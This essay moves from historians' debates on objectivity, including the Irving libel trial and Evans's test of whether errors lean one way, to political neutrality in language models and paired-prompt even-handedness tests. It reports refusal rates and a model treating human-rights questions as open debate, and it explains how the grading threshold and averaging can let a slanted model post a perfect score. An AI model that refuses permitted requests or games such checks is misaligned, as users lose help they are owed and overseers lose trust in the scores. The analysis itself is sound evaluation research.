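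This is partly a dispute about a word. Novick could have replied that he had never attacked fairness, and that Haskell had used "objectivity" to mean fairness and dropped the confused parts of the idea without saying so. Haskell's argument does not support the belief that facts exist before any interpretation. But unlike Novick's verdict that the term is empty, it offers a way to tell a fair book by a committed author from an unfair one. It also means that a historian can keep her political loyalties without giving up her scholarship, as long as she lets the evidence count against her own side.

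In practice this can be unpleasant. The blog post's writer describes reading Michael Kazin's history of the American left as a student and being surprised to find herself furious at its treatment of young radicals who made a hero of Ho Chi Minh. She handed in a scathing summary, and her professor told her to rewrite it with less slang and more attention to Kazin's argument, but didn't ask her to agree with him.

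### Who decides what is fair

Haskell relied on "communities of the competent" to judge whether an account meets his standard. These are trained people who argue with one another and gradually converge. Noll, a historian and a Christian, accepts that this works for questions such as why the North won the Civil War, but doubts that it works for much else.

One of Noll's reasons is that experts can agree and be wrong. In the mid-1980s he met a Romanian Baptist who was raising money to translate theology books that he could not legally distribute at home. The man was sure that communism was about to collapse. Noll thought he was mad, because the specialists Noll read expected the system to last for decades. One correct forecast from an optimist proves little about expertise in general, but it is a fair warning against treating agreement among specialists as evidence.

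Noll's objection about moral questions is harder to answer. People who disagree about abortion also disagree about who is competent to discuss it. Noll says his own community would automatically rule out anyone who denied human rights to an unborn child, and other communities have their own exclusions. Appealing to competent judges then only shifts the argument to who counts as competent. Haskell himself admitted that nobody could fully justify the idea of objective moral obligation.

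This objection seems decisive against using Haskell's standard to settle whether abortion is wrong, but it is weaker against using the standard to decide whether an account of the abortion debate is fair. Noll and his opponents can each tell whether a page describes their own view correctly, even if they will never agree with its author. People who hold a view are usually better judges of whether it is described correctly than a panel of experts, though some partisans will reject any description that doesn't endorse them.

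Critics might also suspect that detachment favours the status quo. A good test is a lawsuit from the 1980s in which a US government agency accused the retailer Sears of keeping women out of well-paid sales jobs on commission. Two historians of women testified on opposite sides. Alice Kessler-Harris, for the agency, argued that women had generally taken whatever work employers opened to them. Rosalind Rosenberg, for Sears, argued that differences in what men and women wanted from work could partly explain why fewer women held these jobs. Sears won, and many feminist scholars condemned Rosenberg for helping it win. Haskell, writing with the law professor Sanford Levinson, defended her.

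Whatever one thinks of Rosenberg's evidence, a historian who tells a court that the record is ambiguous helps the defendant, because the accuser has to prove the case. Caution therefore has political effects, though they don't always protect the powerful. The same caution helps a dissident whom a government has accused on thin evidence. Haskell's standard is clearly not neutral in its effects, and he never said it would be.

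A more serious worry is that historians can enter into only those rival views that they know about and think worth considering. The white historians who agreed about Reconstruction may well have been detached about each other's views. In 1935 the black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois published *Black Reconstruction in America*, which contradicted them, and the profession's leading journal did not review it. Detachment alone could not have corrected their mistake, because it depends on someone in the conversation having reason to object.

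### What Richard Evans checked

In 1996 David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel. Lipstadt had written in *Denying the Holocaust* that he distorted evidence to fit his politics. Under English law the defendants had to prove that her claim was true, so the High Court in London had to decide whether Irving had handled his sources honestly.

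The defence hired Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany at Cambridge, to find out. According to *The Holocaust in Court* (Evans, 2003), he and two doctoral students had about eighteen months and too much material to check it all, including thirty books, Irving's private diaries and research notes, and more than 250 recordings, so they had to be selective. Irving had named a "chain" of documents which, he said, proved that Hitler was probably the best friend the Jews had in the Third Reich. Evans compared what Irving had written about each document with the original. Because Irving considered this evidence his strongest, it was difficult to accuse Evans of hunting for weak spots. As a control, Evans also checked Irving's work on the 1945 bombing of Dresden to see whether any distortion was limited to the subject of Hitler.

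On 30 November 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, noted a telephone call about a trainload of Jews from Berlin, with the words "no liquidation". Irving presented this as proof that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general. The note concerned one train and did not mention Hitler, whom Himmler met only after making the call. An American judge at Nuremberg wrote "this I doubt" beside a single claim by an Auschwitz survivor, and Irving quoted the note as "all this I doubt". For Dresden, Irving printed a document that gave 202,040 dead and an expected final toll of about 250,000. Somebody in the Nazi propaganda ministry had added a zero to each of the real figures. Evans says Irving had earlier agreed that the document was a forgery.

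Mr Justice Charles Gray heard the case without a jury and gave judgment for Lipstadt and Penguin on 11 April 2000. In *Trial Judgement*, Gray insisted that his job was to decide how Irving had treated the available evidence, not what had happened under the Nazis. He considered nineteen instances of alleged distortion and found the criticisms "almost invariably well-founded". He judged Irving by what an "objective historian" would have done. Such a historian must be even-handed with evidence, meaning that "he cannot pick and choose without adequate reason", and must make clear to readers when he is speculating.

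One of the nineteen shows how Irving picked and chose his evidence. Walter Bruns, a German general, described the shooting of thousands of Jews near Riga and said he later heard of an order against such shootings. Irving used the order but left out that it banned only shootings "on that scale", that the killing was to continue more discreetly, and that Bruns had also heard that Hitler had ordered the Berlin Jews to be shot.

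When asked about such omissions, Irving often blamed lack of space. He said one witness's testimony was too long to include, but it ran to no more than five pages. He said another detail would have bored an audience. The excuse of space failed because he repeatedly left out evidence against Hitler. It was not absurd in itself, since every historian has to leave things out, as Beard had argued.

### Why the direction of errors matters

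Gray accepted that historians "make mistakes, misread and misconstrue documents and overlook material evidence". The question was whether Irving's mistakes were of this ordinary kind. Evans had argued that a careless historian's errors will sometimes help his argument and sometimes harm it, whereas Irving's all supported the same argument. Gray agreed, having seen no instance where Irving misread the evidence in a way that made Hitler look worse.

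If a sloppy but honest historian makes ten independent mistakes, each as likely to help Hitler's reputation as to hurt it, the chance that all ten help is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Carelessness could explain any one of them, such as misreading a word in Himmler's difficult handwriting, but it is unlikely to explain ten that all point the same way.

The inference depends on three conditions. The critic must look for errors that favour Hitler and errors that don't, because counting only the first kind cannot show which way the errors lean overall. The errors must also be reasonably independent, since one false belief early in a book can produce a dozen later errors. Finally, there must be a right answer to compare each passage with. The test works well on a mistranslation but is much harder to apply to the choice of an opening scene or main character, because no document can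 establish which choice was correct.

Even a sound count establishes only that something pushed the errors one way, not that the author meant to deceive. A sincere admirer of Hitler might misread many documents in Hitler's favour without noticing. Gray seems to have understood this, since he based his finding of deliberate falsification not only on the pattern but also on how gross some of the errors were and on Irving's poor explanations and double standards. Irving doubted survivors of Auschwitz but trusted Hitler's adjutants, and he dismissed inconvenient documents as forgeries while relying on doubtful ones that suited him. Gray added Irving's contacts with neo-Nazis and his antisemitism only after these points, as evidence of motive.

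Some observers disliked this last part. Schneider (2001), in *Past Imperfect*, quotes a columnist who thought it "marshy ground" to treat political activism as a reason to deny that somebody is an objective historian. But Gray had already found that Irving misrepresented the evidence, and he praised Irving's military history, though Irving held the same opinions when he wrote it. The complaint would be fair if Gray had started from Irving's politics. Schneider draws seven rules from the judgment, none of which requires a historian to have no politics. They include treating sources with appropriate reservations, considering counter-evidence, and not misleading by omitting parts of documents.

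The standard also does not require historians to agree. The defence called both Christopher Browning and Peter Longerich, who disagreed about when the Nazis made the crucial decision to exterminate the Jews of Europe. Browning dated the decision to September or October 1941, and Longerich to April 1942. Evans considered this a legitimate disagreement because neither man was doctoring the documents.

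Gray's conduct illustrates Haskell's distinction. He wrote that he had always supposed the evidence for mass killing in the gas chambers at Auschwitz to be compelling, and that he had set this preconception aside. He granted that Irving had made valid points about individual documents and witnesses. He rejected several of the defence's charges, including one that Irving had suppressed a widow's testimony, which was at least third-hand and which Irving said he had not read. He still found overwhelmingly for the defence. A judge who wanted to look neutral might have found partly for each side, but that judgment would have been less objective.

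Irving was an easy case, however, because checking his account against the documents was enough to discredit it. The two histories of the Dust Bowl that Cronon compared tell opposite stories, yet both would easily pass Gray's test. The test can disqualify an account, but it gives little help in choosing between two honest ones.

### Footnotes, archives, rivals and reviews

Stack (2025), in *Objectivity and the historian*, repeats Evans's illustration of the limits of interpretation, which compares historians to painters sitting around a mountain. Their pictures will differ, but anyone who paints a fried egg has gone wrong. Stack accepts this and goes further. He argues that objectivity belongs mainly to the profession and only secondarily to the individual historian, because historians approach it by testing one another's work against shared standards. The standards he lists are a commitment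 to checking sources, balance in using evidence, and openness about methods, motives and funding.

The Irving case shows how these practices work and how slow they are. Irving's books had elaborate footnotes, which gave readers the impression of solid support. Evans used the same footnotes to find the documents he needed to check. A footnote lets even a hostile reader check a claim, though it doesn't make the claim true. Archives matter for the same reason. Himmler's appointment diary, which turned up in Moscow in the 1990s, showed that he had not yet met Hitler when he made the call.

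When a book carries its author's name, critics know whom to hold responsible, and the author has a reputation to lose. Readers can also compare the book with the author's others, which is how Richard Evans could see that David Irving's errors ran in one direction. Rival historians have a motive to look for errors, since a historian who has built a career on one date for the Nazis' decision to murder Europe's Jews will read the case for another date very closely.

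Much of this checking should happen in reviews. Paul (2022), in *Historians' Virtues*, calls such genres "contact zones" between historians' stated ideals and the work they do. But Irving's books received favourable reviews for years, although a few specialists had objected to *Hitler's War* as early as 1977. Checking his work fully took a libel suit, court orders, and a research effort that cost Penguin £2.5 million according to Schneider, which hardly any reader could have managed. The practices make it possible to correct an account, but they do not ensure that anyone will.

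Paul mainly studies the personal qualities, such as impartiality, care and honesty, that historians from ancient Greece to modern America have demanded of each other. He treats these as virtues, meaning settled traits of character rather than techniques. Detachment in Haskell's sense fits this description, since no method can force a person to take in bad news. Paul also shows how people have misused the idea of scholarly virtue. Professors in nineteenth-century Germany trained their students in these virtues but declared women, Catholics and others incapable of acquiring them. A profession that excludes people on such grounds will have fewer members who can point out its unfairness.

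For this reason Stack wants historians from a wider range of backgrounds. He notes that scientists' efforts at objectivity once removed some prejudices but left sexist and racist assumptions in place. This began to change only when the people harmed by those assumptions joined in. He also thinks historians do not have to suppress themselves, because their own experience suggests questions. The #MeToo movement, for example, led one historian to look again at sexual assault in nineteenth-century Japan. Stack adds that background does not guarantee what a person will write, and that his own standpoint should not be his "endpoint".

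The argument ought to apply to politics too. Stack describes the profession's make-up in terms of gender, race and class, though he also praises "diversity of thought" in general. Kazin wrote in 1992 that scholars of modern America were overwhelmingly liberal or radical and had largely avoided studying conservative movements they detested. If objectivity depends on colleagues who will object, a profession that leans heavily one way has a problem that individual honesty can't solve. Morison had noticed the same thing in 1950.

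### The 2025 dispute over American history

On 27 March 2025, four months before his order on neutral AI, President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". It accused unnamed people of a "concerted and widespread effort to rewrite our nation's history" and of replacing objective facts with ideology. It mainly targeted the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the national museums. An accompanying White House fact sheet accused those museums of displaying "improper, divisive, or anti-American ideology".

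The historians' associations replied within days. The American Historical Association's *Historians Defend the Smithsonian* (2025) called the accusation "simply untrue", described the museums' scholarship as careful and based on evidence, and said the order "completely misconstrues the nature of historical work". Twenty-two organisations had signed the statement at an early count. In *Trump Cannot Win his War on History* (2025), David Blight, then president of the Organization of American Historians, treated the order as an attack on his fellow historians and on curators, and linked it to a wider right-wing programme on race, gender and schools.

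The White House's complaint had some basis. One of the order's examples was a chart from the National Museum of African American History and Culture that listed hard work, individualism and the nuclear family as features of white culture, and the museum had withdrawn it in 2020 after complaints. The political lean that Kazin described also gives conservatives some reason to suspect that historians will miss such faults. A general assurance that the museums do careful work doesn't answer a complaint about a particular display.

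The order's main charge is that historians are rewriting history, but there is nothing improper in doing that when they find new evidence or notice that an old account left somebody out. The accepted history of Reconstruction badly needed rewriting. A rewrite is objectionable if it mishandles the evidence, which critics have to show case by case, as Evans did with Irving. The order also demanded objectivity while prescribing a conclusion, and a historian can't always supply both. It called for federal sites to be "uplifting" and to remind Americans of their "consistent progress" towards a better union. A curator who had to keep to that storyline could not give full weight to the decades after Reconstruction, when Southern states took the vote away from most of their black citizens.

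### What an objective account has to do

Haskell, Gray, Evans and Stack differ in emphasis, but their standards overlap enough to yield a list. An account can meet all of these requirements and still favour one side:

- It reports its sources accurately and does not cut the parts that change their meaning.
- It includes evidence that bears directly on its conclusion, even when that evidence is unwelcome.
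- It applies the same tests to evidence on every side.
- It describes rival views, including those of people outside the usual argument, in terms that their holders would recognise.
- It separates established fact from inference, speculation and moral judgment.
- Its errors and omissions, counted over many cases, do not consistently favour one side.
- It lets readers trace its claims, and somebody who disagrees with it can get its mistakes corrected.

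## Whether the argument carries over from a historian to a language model

Beard's argument about selection does not require the author to be a person, so it also applies to a chatbot's reply. But a historian makes most of her choices herself and can be asked to explain them. The choices behind a chatbot's reply about the death penalty, for example, come from thousands of people, most of whom never had that subject in mind, and from automatic procedures that nobody checks case by case.

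### Where a model's selections come from

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training data of three families of models whose developers publish it. The researchers used two other language models to sort large samples of documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. The true gap may be wider, because the sorting missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

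The widest gap was in a small dataset of example dialogues that developers use after the main training. Developers compile such datasets deliberately, though probably without thinking about party politics.

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, and compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with those in the training text. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that the text caused the models' lean, because nobody changed the text to test the effect. It also doesn't show what the right ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be. Equal numbers of each would overrepresent whichever side writes less.

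The people who rate a model's replies also influence it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot replies on gender-related subjects. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, and conservatives found the replies more emotionally aware than liberals did. When the researchers trained separate models on each group's ratings, the models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

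The method of combining ratings had larger effects. Training on every rating reduced toxic language about one and a half times as much as training on the majority's rating, and six times as much as training only on ratings that were unanimous. Majority voting discards the minority's judgment, though an engineer who chooses it may regard the choice as technical. Ali and colleagues did not measure political slant, so their experiment is evidence of how raters' views get into a model, but not of which party benefits.

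Companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters and score far more replies than people could. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Some groups' opinions consistently matched the models better than others', and the ranking of political parties by how well they matched was especially stable across models. Southerners with less formal education matched best, although chatbots are usually accused of being liberal. Guessing a finished model's political lean from a single stage of its training is risky.

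Written principles are the most visible choice. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank replies. The company concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Even a model that followed the document perfectly would still have to choose, for example, which facts about executions to mention, because an instruction to treat viewpoints with equal depth doesn't specify them.

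An assistant that can search the web must also decide whether to search and which sources to use. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched for 92% and 95% of more than 600 test questions about the US midterm elections. Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed 366,000 citations by search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9% were to news outlets, but these were concentrated on a few outlets and leaned clearly left. Yang classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, so a scrupulous newspaper shared mostly by Democrats would count as left-leaning. Yang also found no significant link between the lean of the cited news and which of two answers users preferred, so user ratings alone would probably not correct this lean.

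Finally, a reply must have some length and format. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model graders preferred structured replies 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. Structure is a kind of framing, since a bulleted list can make a major consideration and a trivial one look equally important.

### Two hundred and ten replies to one question

Suppose ten considerations bear on whether to abolish the death penalty, five on each side, and a reply has room for four. Of the 210 possible selections, 10 come entirely from one side, 100 take three considerations from one side and one from the other, and 100 take two from each. A rule that requires two from each side therefore excludes 110 selections but gives no basis for choosing among the remaining 100.

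Those hundred replies differ a great deal. Each shares no arguments with nine of the others. One reply combines the two strongest arguments for abolition with the two weakest for retention, another combines the two weakest for abolition with the two strongest for retention, and both follow the rule. The four arguments in each reply can also appear in 24 different orders, which makes 2,400 balanced replies, not counting differences in wording.

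Someone also had to divide the topic into two sides. The cost of appeals usually counts as an argument for abolition, but some supporters of the death penalty see it as a reason to shorten appeals. If we count it as an argument for retention instead, 40 of the 100 balanced replies become three-to-one in favour of retention. The division also leaves out people who would keep the penalty in law but suspend executions until courts make fewer mistakes.

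A longer reply with room for all ten considerations would remove the choice of which to include, but there would still be more than 3.6 million ways to order them, and somebody had to draw up the list of ten. Counting also treats every consideration as equally strong. If the evidence on one point is poor, giving it a quarter of the reply makes it look better than it is.

### Fisher and colleagues' case that neutrality is impossible

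In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

Some of their reasons are philosophical. What looks neutral to one person looks biased to another. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are political positions too, so staying in the middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and other people can't fully know its makers' intentions.

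They add technical reasons. Training text and human ratings contain biases, a few of them deliberate. Models generate text partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted reply.

The point about the middle is the most convincing, because a compromise between abolishing and keeping the death penalty, such as executing only mass murderers, is a policy that many people on both sides oppose. The point about inaction fits governments better than chatbots, because a reader whose chatbot won't discuss the death penalty can look elsewhere. The difficulty of confirming neutrality doesn't make it impossible. Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias "an unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than their title makes. They also allow that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. This kind requires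 political principles to be justified without assuming that one conception of the good life is superior.

Ceron and colleagues also call real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance might mean including defenses of Nazism. That is a good reason not to want complete neutrality, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

Fisher and colleagues see reasons both for and against neutrality. Neutrality respects people's right to make up their own minds, and it suits questions on which nobody can be sure who is right. But many users prefer models that agree with them, and a reply that covers every viewpoint can overwhelm its reader. Treating both sides alike can also make a reply less accurate if one side's sources are less reliable.

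They still want developers to try, and they rely on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz's idea fits awkwardly with their claim that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because it is hard to say how close a reply is to a point that doesn't exist. The counting example suggests that replies can be compared without such a point. A reply with two considerations from each side is less lopsided than one with four from the same side, and people can agree on that without agreeing which of the hundred balanced replies is the neutral one.

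### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality in a single output, a whole system, or the "ecosystem" of all the AI systems in use.

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and refusing only one side's requests is itself a bias |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | Users may be confused, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
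| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, replies grow long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted reply and labels the slant | The label does not remove the slant's influence |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Replies can't suit the individual, and the shared reply may itself be slanted |
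| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own lean | Users hear their existing beliefs repeated |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users who know about a bias may still be swayed by it |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Contradictory replies confuse people, and some systems may spread falsehoods |

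They rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. No technique does well on all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control.

Reflective neutrality hardly deserves its name, because a system that told every supporter of the death penalty that it deters murder, and every opponent that it doesn't, would give each user a one-sided account, even though it favoured neither side overall. Fisher and colleagues themselves mark it as failing on fairness. They also find that most current models lean liberal, which is a practical problem for diversity, because a user who consults several models may not get several points of view.

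A developer could use a fixed decision tree to choose among the output techniques, based, for example, on whether a question has several debated answers. Fisher and colleagues admit that this is hard to apply to "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people disagree about whether the answer is debated. The developer could instead let users' preferences guide the choice, but this favours majorities.

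### What they found when they assessed ten models

The researchers then checked which output techniques ten models from 2024 and early 2025 used. They asked the models about voting procedures, human rights, 150 political topics and 17 conspiracy theories, and included some harmful requests. They decided in advance which technique was appropriate for each kind of question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the replies.

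On the political topics, where the researchers wanted several viewpoints, GPT-4o provided them 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in only 69% of its replies and took a side without saying so in 21%. The order changed on human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time and Claude only 8%, because Claude usually presented the issue as open to debate.

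Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, concludes that open-source models are more biased overall. On the political topics, that finding depends heavily on which models are compared. Two open models, R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, took sides most often, but two others, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, did so less often than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

The classifications are also somewhat unreliable. Two people checked samples of them and agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time on average, but only half the time on human rights. The researchers' own standpoint also matters. They took the rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes asylum and medical care, and American parties disagree about what governments owe people on both. A model that presents two views on medical care may just be describing that disagreement.

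More importantly, the assessment records what type of reply a model gave, not how well it chose its arguments. All hundred balanced replies about the death penalty would count as "reasonable pluralism", including the one that presents the two weakest arguments for keeping it.

### How a model differs from a historian

Critics can examine a historian's career and other books, but a chatbot's reply has no named author. It comes from a company, but no one at the company wrote it or can explain why it mentioned deterrence and not cost. Every reader of a book also sees the same text, so a reviewer can warn the others. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, usually in private, and the company may replace the model before anyone has studied it properly.

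A language model's answers often have no footnotes. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that Google's Gemini models seldom cited any sources, even with web search. When a model does cite pages, the citations can support what it retrieved, but they can't show which of millions of training documents made the model more likely to give one argument than another.

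These differences strengthen the case against taking a claim of neutrality on trust, because they make the results of selection harder to notice and correct than they are in a historian's work. They don't make selection itself any harder to avoid.

A slant is more serious in a chatbot than in a historian because so many people use the same chatbot. People who read different histories of the Dust Bowl encounter several frames, and some of the historians' leanings cancel out, whereas people who ask one chatbot get the same leanings in different wordings. Switching to a competitor may not help much, because Ceron and colleagues found very similar positions in the training collections they studied, even though the collections didn't overlap. However, according to *Clash of Languages* (2026), the slant of text that a model is asked to make neutral depends on the language of the request, and speakers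 of less widely supported languages are the least likely to be able to compare answers.

Other differences weaken the argument. Beard assumed an author with limited space, writing for readers who couldn't reply. A chatbot's user can ask for the best case on the other side, or for whatever the first reply left out. If a question involves ten considerations and each reply has room for four, three replies could cover them all. This is an advantage over a book, but mainly for users who already suspect that something is missing. Many will stop after the first reply, and the later replies draw on the same training as the first.

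The most important advantage is that researchers can test a model thousands of times. Richard Evans had time to check only part of Irving's work. A tester can put the same question to a model repeatedly, change only the user's politics, and count the differences. Suppose every reply leaves out one side's best argument, and that 55% of the time it is the conservative one. Ten replies would be too few to distinguish this pattern from chance, but a thousand would split about 550 to 450, a gap that an even-handed model would produce less than once in 500 such tests. The developer could then retrain the model to reduce the gap.

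Testing makes Haskell's kind of objectivity easier to check in a model than in a person, at least for its requirement that errors and omissions shouldn't consistently favour one side. But testing can't settle everything, because a tester still has to decide which argument is best.

### Could a model be more neutral than any person?

A language model could plausibly become more even-handed than the fairest human writer eventually, if engineers can measure its political lean and reduce it. Human writers have friends, careers and political histories, and even conscientious ones get tired or angry. A model has no reputation to defend, has been trained on the arguments of every faction that publishes much, and can write for either side without tiring.

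Some of the best evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users add short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X displays a note when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that posted 1,614 notes over three months, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all marked a larger share of the AI notes as helpful. Raters called the note argumentative or biased in 15% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 22% of critical ratings of human notes on the same posts.

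The results across the whole platform are less clear. In Li and Bakker's data, X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes collected fewer ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found the opposite, with 14.1% of AI notes rated helpful compared with 9.0% of human ones.

The advantage was also uneven. In one version of Li and Bakker's analysis, the AI led by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among centrist and left-leaning raters, but by only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI won 54% of the rest. The AI notes averaged 36 words and did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. The human notes came from volunteers on X, who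 often cited other posts on X, a much lower standard than a careful historian's work. Writing these notes also doesn't involve answering questions like whether to abolish the death penalty, which no source can settle.

The AI was worse at deciding whether to write a note. Critical raters called its notes unnecessary more often than human-written notes, frequently because it had corrected a joke or an opinion. Choosing what to correct is also a form of selection, and a set of perfectly worded notes can still be slanted if the writer corrects one side's exaggerations more often than the other's.

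People also did much of the work that made these notes acceptable to both sides. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with 86% growth in the notes that X shows widely, but human raters still judge every note. No such raters review a chatbot's ordinary replies before readers see them. Li and Bakker also had to tell their AI to look for sources across the ideological spectrum, and they filtered out notes that sounded too opinionated. A model may well follow such instructions more consistently than a person would, but someone still has to decide what range of views the spectrum covers.

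## Tests that put matched requests from opposing sides

A tester can tell that a model helps one political side more than the other without knowing what a neutral reply would look like. She sends the model two requests on the same topic, written from opposing sides, and compares the replies. Researchers use these paired prompts to test for even-handedness. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests from autumn 2025 both use variations of this method, with a grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria.

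### How two replies become a score

Anthropic had been comparing replies to paired prompts by hand since February 2025, and in November it released an automated version with 1,350 pairs. They cover 150 topics in American politics, each in nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, summaries of the research behind a position, and funny stories that argue for it. The variety is useful because a model that writes equally good essays for both sides may still write jokes about only one of them.

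According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description that accompanies the prompts, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether reply A is better, reply B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. It judges arguments on evidence and persuasive force, stories on originality and craft, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Anthropic takes the probability that the grader assigns to "similarly helpful" and counts the pair as even-handed if that probability is above one half. The tested model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

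Here is a pair in this format, with invented replies and probabilities. One user asks for a persuasive essay on why the United States should abolish the death penalty, and another asks for one on why it should keep it. Both essays have five paragraphs. The abolition essay names two prisoners whom courts cleared and gives the cost of capital trials in three states. The retention essay mentions deterrence and victims' families but cites no cases or figures, and its last paragraph concedes that many experts disagree. The grader assigns a probability of 0.60 to the abolition essay being better, 0.05 to the retention essay being better, and 0.35 to the two being similar. The pair fails because the probability that the essays are similar is below 0.5.

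Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the retention essay now describes a murder, quotes the victim's daughter and cites a study of deterrence, but still ends weakly. The grader puts 0.55 on "similarly helpful", 0.42 on the abolition essay and 0.03 on the retention essay. The pair now passes and counts as much as a pair at 0.99. If all 1,350 pairs had these scores, the model would score 100%, even though the grader gave the liberal essay a higher probability than the conservative one every time.

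Anthropic's other two measures apply to each reply separately. For refusals, the grader rates how fully the reply did what the user asked, without penalizing caveats or apologies. For opposing perspectives, the grader uses a scale from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, hedging so heavy that the position is hard to find. A 4 or 5 counts as acknowledging the other side, and Anthropic treats a higher percentage of these replies as better. That is odd for persuasive essays, because an essay that scored 5 would be a bad one.

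Anthropic averages these two measures across each pair, which can hide a difference between the sides. A model that hedged every conservative essay and no liberal one would score 50% for opposing perspectives, the same as a model that hedged half the essays on each side. The main measure should catch most such cases, since a hedged essay is less persuasive.

### The scores in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic ran the test on six models. The last column below converts each score into the approximate number of pairs that failed.

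| Model | Developer | System prompt | Even-handed | Failed pairs, of 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% | 40 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% | 81 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% | 149 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% | 459 |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 refused almost no requests. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%.

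The comparison between companies is rough because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, though Gemini came first without one.

Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The score rose because the model handled requests for humorous stories with a political point, and for attempts to convince the user of a position, more fairly. The result without a system prompt is more informative because businesses that build products on Claude can leave out Anthropic's instructions. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called that model slightly more even-handed than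 Opus 5. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

By October Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is automated, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the result. It ran 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, which found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is reassuring but can't confirm 99%, because a model that treated only 92% of pairs evenly would still get a perfect 36 about one time in twenty.

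With scores this high, the direction of the remaining failures matters more than their number. At 98.3%, about 23 pairs fail. If 12 of them favour liberals and 11 favour conservatives, the failures are probably noise. A split of 22 to 1 would give the same percentage but suggest a lean, by the same reasoning that Mr Justice Gray applied to David Irving's mistakes. The grader's probabilities already indicate which reply was better, so Anthropic could publish the split with almost no extra work.

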